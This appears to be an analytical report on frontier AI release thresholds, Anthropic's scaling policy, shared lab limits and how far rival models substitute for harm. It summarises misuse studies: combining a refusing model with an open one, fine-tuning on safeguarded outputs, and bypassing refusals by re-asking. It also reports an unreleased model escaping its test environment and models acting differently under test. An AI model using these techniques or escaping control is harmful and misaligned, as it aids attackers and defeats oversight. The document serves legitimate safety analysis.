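Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks promises to pause were never a good idea for a company acting alone, because nobody can specify in advance when a pause would help. That depends on the political climate and on what evidence other people would find convincing. Crossing one of the old thresholds could have required a long pause or security that no company could achieve, so Anthropic's staff were under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed it.

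Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic in the climate of early 2026 would have made the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encouraged its rivals. A company in the lead can more credibly propose that everyone stop. Karnofsky doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, and would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

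Karnofsky also denies that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. Some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. If these companies put almost no weight on the harm, conditional promises won't restrain them either. Karnofsky therefore presents Appendix A as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem. If it instead required Anthropic to pause unless there was positive evidence of its competitors' restraint, Anthropic might have to make a sacrifice that nobody thought useful.

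Williams and Freund at first took a negative view of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but came to cautiously favour it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and say so. They prefer the third option, partly because they had always thought a pause unlikely.

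They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending deployment won't cause the same alarm. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also suggest some low-cost unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

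Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much more critical, and identifies a missing scenario in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety. Mowshowitz considers this the most likely case and expects Anthropic to go ahead if it thinks its own safeguards are sufficiently better than the competitor's. Even where Appendix A does apply, Anthropic itself judges whether its argument for safety is strong. The new policy also drops the 2023 version's requirement that the company stay able to pause.

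Mowshowitz puts most weight on Anthropic's ability to change its commitments at any time. This matters more for a conditional promise than for a private decision rule, because the promise works only if rivals believe it. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that Anthropic will keep its promise and, if it does, a 90% chance that it will judge the conditions met. The rival should put the chance of restraint at 72%, which is below the 78% it needed in the assurance game. Karnofsky would presumably reply that the old policy's promise to pause gave rivals no assurance either, because nobody expected Anthropic to keep it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the new policy more believable.

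### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the pace there would be without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by about 81.

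On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of research.

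METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of double, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

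The determination doesn't by itself trigger a delay under Appendix A. The first scenario requires that Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model. Its expectations about future models arguably meet this requirement, although it hasn't publicly said which models it means or when they will arrive. But the scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, and Anthropic does not appear to have claimed to have any. Its behaviour suggests that it considers its rivals close. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

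The second scenario requires strong evidence that every competitor near this level can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic has not published such evidence, and its redactions make it equally hard for a rival to check Anthropic. The third scenario could apply whenever a competitor develops a better safeguard, but Anthropic doesn't promise a delay in that case. On the public evidence, Anthropic is in the gap, or in a situation too unclear for either promise of delay to apply.

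Anthropic has said it is still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and will report further. It does not appear to have said which scenario, if any, it thinks applies. An earlier amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November, mentioned a possible change to the policy. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a revision to ensure that humans remain in control of developing frontier models. The reported passage does not make this depend on what competitors do.

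But crossing the threshold brings the company's own plans into force. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one of them, a system that finds ways round its safeguards better than outside testers do, as completed on 6 October. Others may not be ready, because in February Anthropic expected to reach the threshold in early 2027 at the soonest and to have met most of its safety goals by then. According to Mowshowitz, its target date for moving towards comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development was 1 January 2027.

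### Limits that every lab would share

If labs agreed on one limit, none of them would have to judge alone whether its competitors were careful enough. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a version of this idea in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI that develops its own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company backed a pause on condition that several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, "agree to stop under the same conditions". Mowshowitz similarly reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not other labs do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

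Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposed a law regulating AI labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

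This wait limits how a lab uses a model internally, so it's not a release threshold. It would give evaluators time to examine the model before the lab depended on it, while the lab could presumably continue its research with older models. Because every lab covered by the law would have to wait, each would lose much less ground to competitors than if it waited alone. Outsiders can't see when a lab starts using a model internally, so enforcing the rule would depend on the evaluators inside the labs.

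On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the *i*th word in a text of *N* words,

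$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each word from four equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity. If labs ran their models on the same secret text, they could compare the models using a single number, which is much simpler than comparing safety arguments. In the two-lab game, this would help each lab detect whether the other had broken the agreement.

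Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That could make a model much better at breaking into hospital software without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

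Even if labs could measure capability perfectly, they would also need to know about a rival's safeguards, which may differ greatly between two models with the same score. OpenAI's proposal depends on someone deciding whether those safeguards are adequate. Unless the labs also agree who decides, they will return at every limit to the dispute over what counts as a strong argument.

Agreements between labs may also break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting supply. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work could proceed without one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber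 of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A published conditional commitment is probably safer than a negotiated limit because a lab can adopt it without talking to its rivals, though the lawsuit shows that labs can be sued even over public statements. A limit that the government imposes by law would largely avoid the problem because the labs would not have to agree on anything.

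## Whether a rival's release lowers the harm of releasing or raises the cost of waiting

A looser release threshold makes sense only if a rival's model would cause much of the same harm anyway, or if the world loses something when a careful lab waits. Labs that compare themselves with competitors rely mainly on the first claim, which is most plausible for misuse.

### Would attackers use the rival's model?

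Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a lab could weaken its safeguards to match an equally capable rival without raising the total risk of misuse. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

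Governments publish comparisons of open models, so professional criminals can easily find out which ones would help them attack a computer network. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated this Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release. It also found that the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. An amateur is less likely to read such reports. Williams and colleagues imagine a terrorist who picks a well-known model over a more dangerous one. This terrorist becomes more likely to succeed if the lab behind the well-known model weakens its filters.

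Open models are also cheap to use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran several models through a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused other tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

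The evidence on refusals is mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Anyone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals, though this takes some skill and hardware.

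Attackers don't always seem to switch to the least protected model. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude, although open models with weaker safeguards were available. They may have needed abilities that open models lacked, or preferred a more convenient tool. Either way, open models were not a full substitute for Claude for these attackers at the time.

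### Attackers who use two models

A cautious lab's model can cause harm even if it never answers a malicious request. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this by trying to produce programs with a deliberate security flaw. They asked a protected model, Claude 3 Opus, to write a secure program, then asked a weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, to add the flaw. The test had 300 cases, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in at most about 3% of cases because it was not capable enough. The two models together succeeded in 43%.

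These models are now old, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) ran a similar test with newer ones. An open model split each dangerous biology question into six sub-questions, put them to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, and used the answers. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Open model | Task | Open model alone | Combined with a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
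| Llama 2 70B | Flawed programs | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | Flawed programs | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Flawed programs | 25% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Biology questions | 0.34 | 0.71 with GPT-5, 0.81 with Gemini 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Biology questions | 0.68 | 0.78 with GPT-5, 0.88 with Gemini 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | Biology questions | 0.73 | 0.73 with GPT-5, 0.85 with Gemini 2.5 |

Combining models generally helps less when the open model already does well alone. The large gain for Llama 3.1 is partly misleading because the model refused some questions when used alone and so scored poorly. An attacker who removed those refusals would have less need for a second model.

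Attackers can also use a protected model to train an open one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions about making harmless chemicals. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on these answers, which means that they trained it further on them. They then tested it on eight chemical-weapons tasks and measured how much of its gap to an unrestricted Claude it had closed:

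$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned model} - \text{original open model}}{\text{unrestricted Claude} - \text{original open model}}$$

The share was about 39%, and it rose with the capability of the protected model and the amount of training data. Training on harmful answers worked even better, so Claude's safeguards prevented some of the harm.

A careless rival can therefore make a careful lab's release more harmful, because an attacker can do harm by combining the careful lab's harmless answers with an open model. The substitution share for harm, *h*, is then negative. If the combination increases the harm by half, the cost of false release in the running example rises from 1,000 to 1,500, and the release threshold falls from 0.99% to 0.66%. This matters most for the lab with the strongest model, because an attacker can get the harmless answers elsewhere if other labs already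 sell equally capable protected models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has made the most direct measurement of how much risk a new model adds beyond existing ones. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two open-weight gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible before OpenAI released them in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

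They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets. For some of these questions, it had to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cyber, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and gave it a terminal and a web browser.

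In biology, they compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High capability threshold of its Preparedness Framework in both areas.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
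|---|---|---|
| Unwritten biological know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
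| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not tested |

Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The release looked acceptable for cybersecurity because gpt-oss was weak at hacking, and the study gives no evidence that other open models would have enabled the same harm if gpt-oss had not been released.

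The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or cyber. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release. Because the model had stayed below OpenAI's own threshold, the comparison with rivals was an extra check, and OpenAI didn't need its competitor clause.

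The answer to OpenAI's second question depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI found them capable enough that gpt-oss would add little. No single open model was consistently best, so an attacker trying to match gpt-oss on every test would have had to switch between models.

Outside reviewers from METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

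Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. But they also treated test scores as the only difference between models, although they acknowledged that ease of use could matter. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, which could attract attackers who can't run a bigger model. They warned that a series of small advances could eventually make open models highly dangerous, and said developers should consider absolute as well as relative risk.

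### How far open models are behind

The gpt-oss results do not apply to a lab about to release the world's strongest model, because gpt-oss was no stronger than the best closed models. The evidence from 2026 suggests that if such a lab withheld its model, much less of the harm would happen anyway through open models, at least at first.

UK AISI found that the best open models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another open model, later did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two institutes but was still well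 behind the leading US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

However, K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reported a November 2026 result from the testing company Vals in which a DeepSeek model was only slightly behind Daybreak, a cyber model to which OpenAI restricts access. The gap may depend on the test, since an easier test separates strong models less.

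The government tests did not repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning. CAISI left every model's refusal training in place, and UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a family of open models and compares their answers on 88 safety tasks with those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. This comparison tests the models as released, but an attacker can modify an open model before using it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would require worst-case fine-tuning before any open release.

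A gap of four to seven months limits how much of a new closed model's harm an open model can replace. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over two years, and an open model would replace 90% of what remained once it caught up. The substitution share would then be 64 to 75%, and the release threshold in the running example would be 2.7 to 3.8%. If all the harm fell in the first year, before hospitals had repaired their software, the share would be 38 to 60% and the threshold 1.6 to 2.4%. A rival's closed model could replace the harm sooner, but only if attackers could bypass its safeguards.

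### Accidents

Accidents are harms from a model behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving a patient dangerous medical advice. The total harm depends on how many people use the model. If ten million people use it and it seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, it seriously harms 100 people a year.

A rival's model might have harmed some of these 100 people anyway, depending on what they would have used instead. Suppose 60% would have used a rival's model with the same accident rate. Then 60 of them would still have been harmed, and the substitution share is 60%. If the rival's model had a quarter of the accident rate, that number would drop to 15 people.

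The same customers largely determine how much of the benefit is replaceable. If 60% of them would have used an equally good and equally risky rival model, 60% of both the harm and the benefit would have happened anyway, and the threshold stays at 0.99%. For accidents, a rival's release therefore gives a lab little reason to loosen its threshold, unless the rival's model is more dangerous or less useful than its own.

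The argument is even weaker for a lab that loosens the safeguards on a model it has already released, because its existing users would otherwise have kept the safer version and a rival's carelessness would not have harmed them. The number of people affected can be very large. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

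### Loss of control

For loss of control, Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability. If the risks are independent, the total is slightly less than double:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0199$$

The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, 99% of what the first added. Even if one escape were so catastrophic that a second could do no further harm, the substitution share would be only 1%. In the running example, the cost of false release would then fall from 1,000 to 990, and the threshold would rise from 0.99% to 1.00%.

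Two models built by similar methods may fail for the same reason, so their risks may not be independent. If the first model also escapes in half of the cases in which the second would, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.5% and the substitution share rises to 50%. But the second escape may still cause further harm. Williams and colleagues fear that escaped models could amplify each other's behaviour or exchange code, in which case a rival's release would make one's own more dangerous.

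A lab can also lose control of a model before releasing it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. According to Booz Allen, it found unknown software flaws and escaped from its test environment. Withholding a model from the public therefore removes only part of this risk if the lab keeps using it internally.

### What a lab loses by waiting

If a rival's model would replace 90% of both the harm and the benefit, a positional cost equal to a tenth of the original cost of withholding doubles the threshold, from 0.99% to 2.0%. Small losses from waiting can therefore matter, but only if the world bears them and not just the lab.

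A lead can disappear quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. On UK AISI's hardest cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. A lab that had held back either model for three months would have lost any lead it had in cyber tasks. But a delay hurts a lab only if customers, staff or governments go elsewhere because of it.

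There is also good evidence that customers will use other models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. It found no competitive American open model at that price. But these businesses chose Chinese models when stronger closed American ones were available. This shows that closed models can lose customers over price and flexibility, which is different from losing them because work on safeguards delayed a release by a few months.

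Sources mostly assert the larger harms of waiting without measuring them. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's reliance on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House committee compares Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment, which the United States later had to spend billions of dollars removing. Both arguments concern national dependence, and neither source includes an estimate of what the world loses when one lab waits.

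Anthropic's claim that a developer who pauses can no longer contribute to safety research is also hard to assess. A lab that withholds a finished model can still study it. It loses research capacity only indirectly, if lower revenue forces it to cut staff or computing power, or if it also stops building stronger models. Influence over governments and other labs is even harder to measure. A convincing study would have to compare how a lab's income, staff and policy influence changed after a delay with how they changed at labs that didn't wait.

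Part of the cost to the world is easier to observe. If customers move to a less secure model, attackers can take over their AI agents more easily. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to such attacks than other open models, but less resistant than the closed US models it tested. This supports counting some positional cost when a careful lab would lose its customers to Z.ai, but not when it would lose them to an equally careful competitor.

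Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up. The House committee concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed on a small scale how a developer can transfer abilities by training one model on another's answers. If this happens on a large scale, a lab that waits also slows down its imitators, so waiting weakens its competitive position less than it seems to.

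Waiting can be beneficial if the lab gives defenders early access. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

### Which substitution shares the evidence supports

None of these studies measures a substitution share directly, because they test what models can do and not how much harm people would do with them. They support rough judgements:

| Type of harm | Share that a rival's model would replace | Basis |
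|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model no more capable than existing open ones | Probably high | Biology tests of gpt-oss |
| Misuse that needs the newest closed model's abilities | Low for roughly four to seven months, then possibly high | UK and US cyber tests |
| Misuse that combines a protected model with an open one | Can be negative for the strongest protected model | Experiments on combined models |
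| Accidents after a new release | About the share of users who would otherwise use an equally risky model | Arithmetic; no measurement |
| Accidents after a lab weakens existing safeguards | Close to zero | Existing users would have kept the safer version |
| Loss of control | Close to zero if the risks are independent, higher if they overlap | Arithmetic; no measurement |

If rivals' models could replace most of a model's misuse risk, the release threshold loosens only if they could replace less of its benefit, or if waiting would weaken the developer's competitive position. gpt-oss may be an example of the first case, since other open models could probably replace more of its biological risk than of its medical benefit. Existing open models came close to it on most biology tests, while OpenAI considered it a large improvement in health performance for its cost and nearly as good as o3 on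 a test of medical conversations.

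## What a lab can know about its own model and its rivals' models

To use the threshold formula, a lab needs to estimate the probability that its own model is unsafe and the probability that a comparable but less protected rival model is available. It can test its own model as often as its resources allow, but it mostly has to judge a rival's model from outside. A large enough error in either estimate can lead the lab to release a model it should withhold. For rare harms, even unlimited access to its own model may not give the lab enough evidence.

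### What a clean test proves

Labs like to report clean tests, in which a model gives no harmful answer to any prompt. Kaur works out how far such a result should change a lab's opinion. Suppose an unsafe model complies with a fraction *u* of dangerous requests, such as requests for help with breaking into a hospital's network, and a safe model complies with a smaller fraction *s*. The likelihood ratio of a clean test with *n* prompts is

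$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-u}{1-s}\right)^n$$

Kaur mostly sets *s* at half of *u*, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. If an unsafe model complies with 1 request in 1,000 and a safe one with 1 in 2,000, a run in which the model complies with none of the prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 (unsafe to safe). That result would lower a lab's probability that its model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

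The lab may release the model once this ratio falls to Kaur's limit, τ, which is 1 divided by the product of the cost ratio and the prior odds. With costs of 100 to 1 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. A clean test that strong lowers the probability of unsafe from 50% to 0.99%, the release threshold without a rival. The number of prompts required is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-u)/(1-s)\right]} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{cost ratio} \times \text{prior odds})}{u-s}$$

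The table gives Kaur's results for even prior odds. The last column is the chance that an unsafe model would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts.

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Prompts needed at 100 to 1 | Prompts needed at 10 to 1 | Chance of passing 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
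| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 can still matter, because an attacker who sends 10,000 independent requests to such a model has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A single harmful answer can lower the probability that a model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would comply with 1 harmful request in 100, it should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one lowers that probability from 50% to 13%. If an unsafe model would comply with only 1 in 1,000, the same result raises the probability from 50% to 61%.

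### Why rarity matters more than competition

If a rival is certain to cause 90% of the harm anyway when the lab withholds its model, but would provide none of the benefit, the cost ratio falls from 100 to 10. This only halves the number of prompts the lab needs to test. Each clean answer multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the number needed grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio, and the logarithm of 100 is twice that of 10. But if the harm is ten times rarer, the lab needs ten times as many prompts.

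If a harm were ten times rarer, the cost ratio would have to fall from 100 to about 1.6 to keep the number of prompts needed the same. For that to happen, the rival's model would have to replace 98.4% of the harm. A rival with only an even chance of releasing its model makes very little difference, reducing the cost ratio to 55 and the number of prompts needed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 9,204 to 8,009.

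The saving is exactly half only because the prior odds are even. A tenfold cut in the cost ratio always saves the same number of prompts, about 4,600 at this harm rate. With the 20% prior from the danger-score example, the same cut lowers the requirement from 6,433 prompts to 1,832. Competition therefore changes the requirement by a larger proportion when the lab already has good reason to trust its model.

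Kaur assumes, for illustration, that a lab could run at most 100,000 prompts. That is enough to test for harm rates down to about 1 in 11,000 at a cost ratio of 100 to 1, and down to about 1 in 22,000 at 10 to 1. For rarer harms, Kaur advises labs to rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger tests of this kind.

These figures also depend on what counts as safe. If a safe model complied with a tenth as many dangerous requests as an unsafe one, instead of half as many, a lab would need about 5,100 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If it complied with 90% as many, the lab would need about 46,000. Kaur also had to assume the harm rates, because developers have published few estimates for frontier models.

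### When the prompts resemble one another

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. In practice, testers write many prompts from the same few templates, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which shows roughly how many times more prompts a test needs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A lab with a cost ratio of 100 to 1 then needs about 31,000 prompts, compared with 9,204 if the prompts were independent. If a rival's release cut the ratio to 10 to 1, the lab would need about 15,600, which is still more than 9,204.

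Outsiders usually can't make this correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, which matters more than the number of prompts because users receive individual responses. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information about correlation.

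Test prompts may also differ from real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This may not matter much for misuse, because the prompts are written to resemble attackers' requests and most users aren't attackers. But no large public collection of real attacks exists, so nobody outside the labs can check how close the resemblance is.

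Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common and could hide dangerous capabilities before release.

### Better tests instead of longer ones

For a rare harm, a lab can learn much more from skilled attackers than from extra prompts. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful help from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence.

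Starting from even prior odds, three failed campaigns are enough for a cost ratio of 100 to 1, and two are enough for 10 to 1, so the lab needs one fewer campaign after the rival's release. Each campaign has to start afresh, with different people and no shared information. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answers to earlier ones, they count as one trial.

A skilled team's failure to break a model is weak evidence of safety if the team also breaks most safe models. If the experts can break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, their failure has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67, and five such failures are weaker evidence than a single failure by the first team. A lab therefore needs to know both success rates. It can measure the rate against unsafe models by giving the team a model it knows is dangerous. Kaur writes that labs routinely build such models but almost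 never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate against safe models is harder to measure because the lab first has to know that a model is safe.

### How a lab can misjudge a rival

*q* is the probability that a rival's model is comparable in capability, has weaker safeguards, and is available or soon will be. If a lab is 90% sure of each condition and the three are independent, *q* is 73%. With the costs used earlier and 90% of the harm replaceable, the release threshold is 2.8%, compared with 9.1% if the lab were certain of all three.

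Labs struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards. A lab may have to judge a rival's model from the rival's published claims. Williams and colleagues warn that these claims may be incomplete, rest on different tests or exaggerate the model's performance.

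DeepSeek's own results suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of scientific knowledge, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

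A six-month difference in the estimate of how far behind an open model is can more than double the release threshold. In the earlier example with harm spread evenly over two years, an open model two months behind gives a substitution share of 82.5% and a threshold of 5.4%. An open model eight months behind gives a share of 60% and a threshold of 2.4%.

Independent tests can also be imprecise, especially when they are small. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 didn't gain the ability to run arbitrary code on its target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks are a fair sample, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. Kimi K3 also succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, which is compatible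 with any rate from 0.3% to 45%. An attacker who can try many times may need only a low success rate, so a poor score doesn't rule out substitution.

A rival's safeguards are harder to judge than its capabilities because outsiders can't see some of them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's answers may not reveal everything its developer did before release, and that two developers can reach the same level of protection by different methods. They also note that companies don't seem to have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so a reliable comparison is unlikely.

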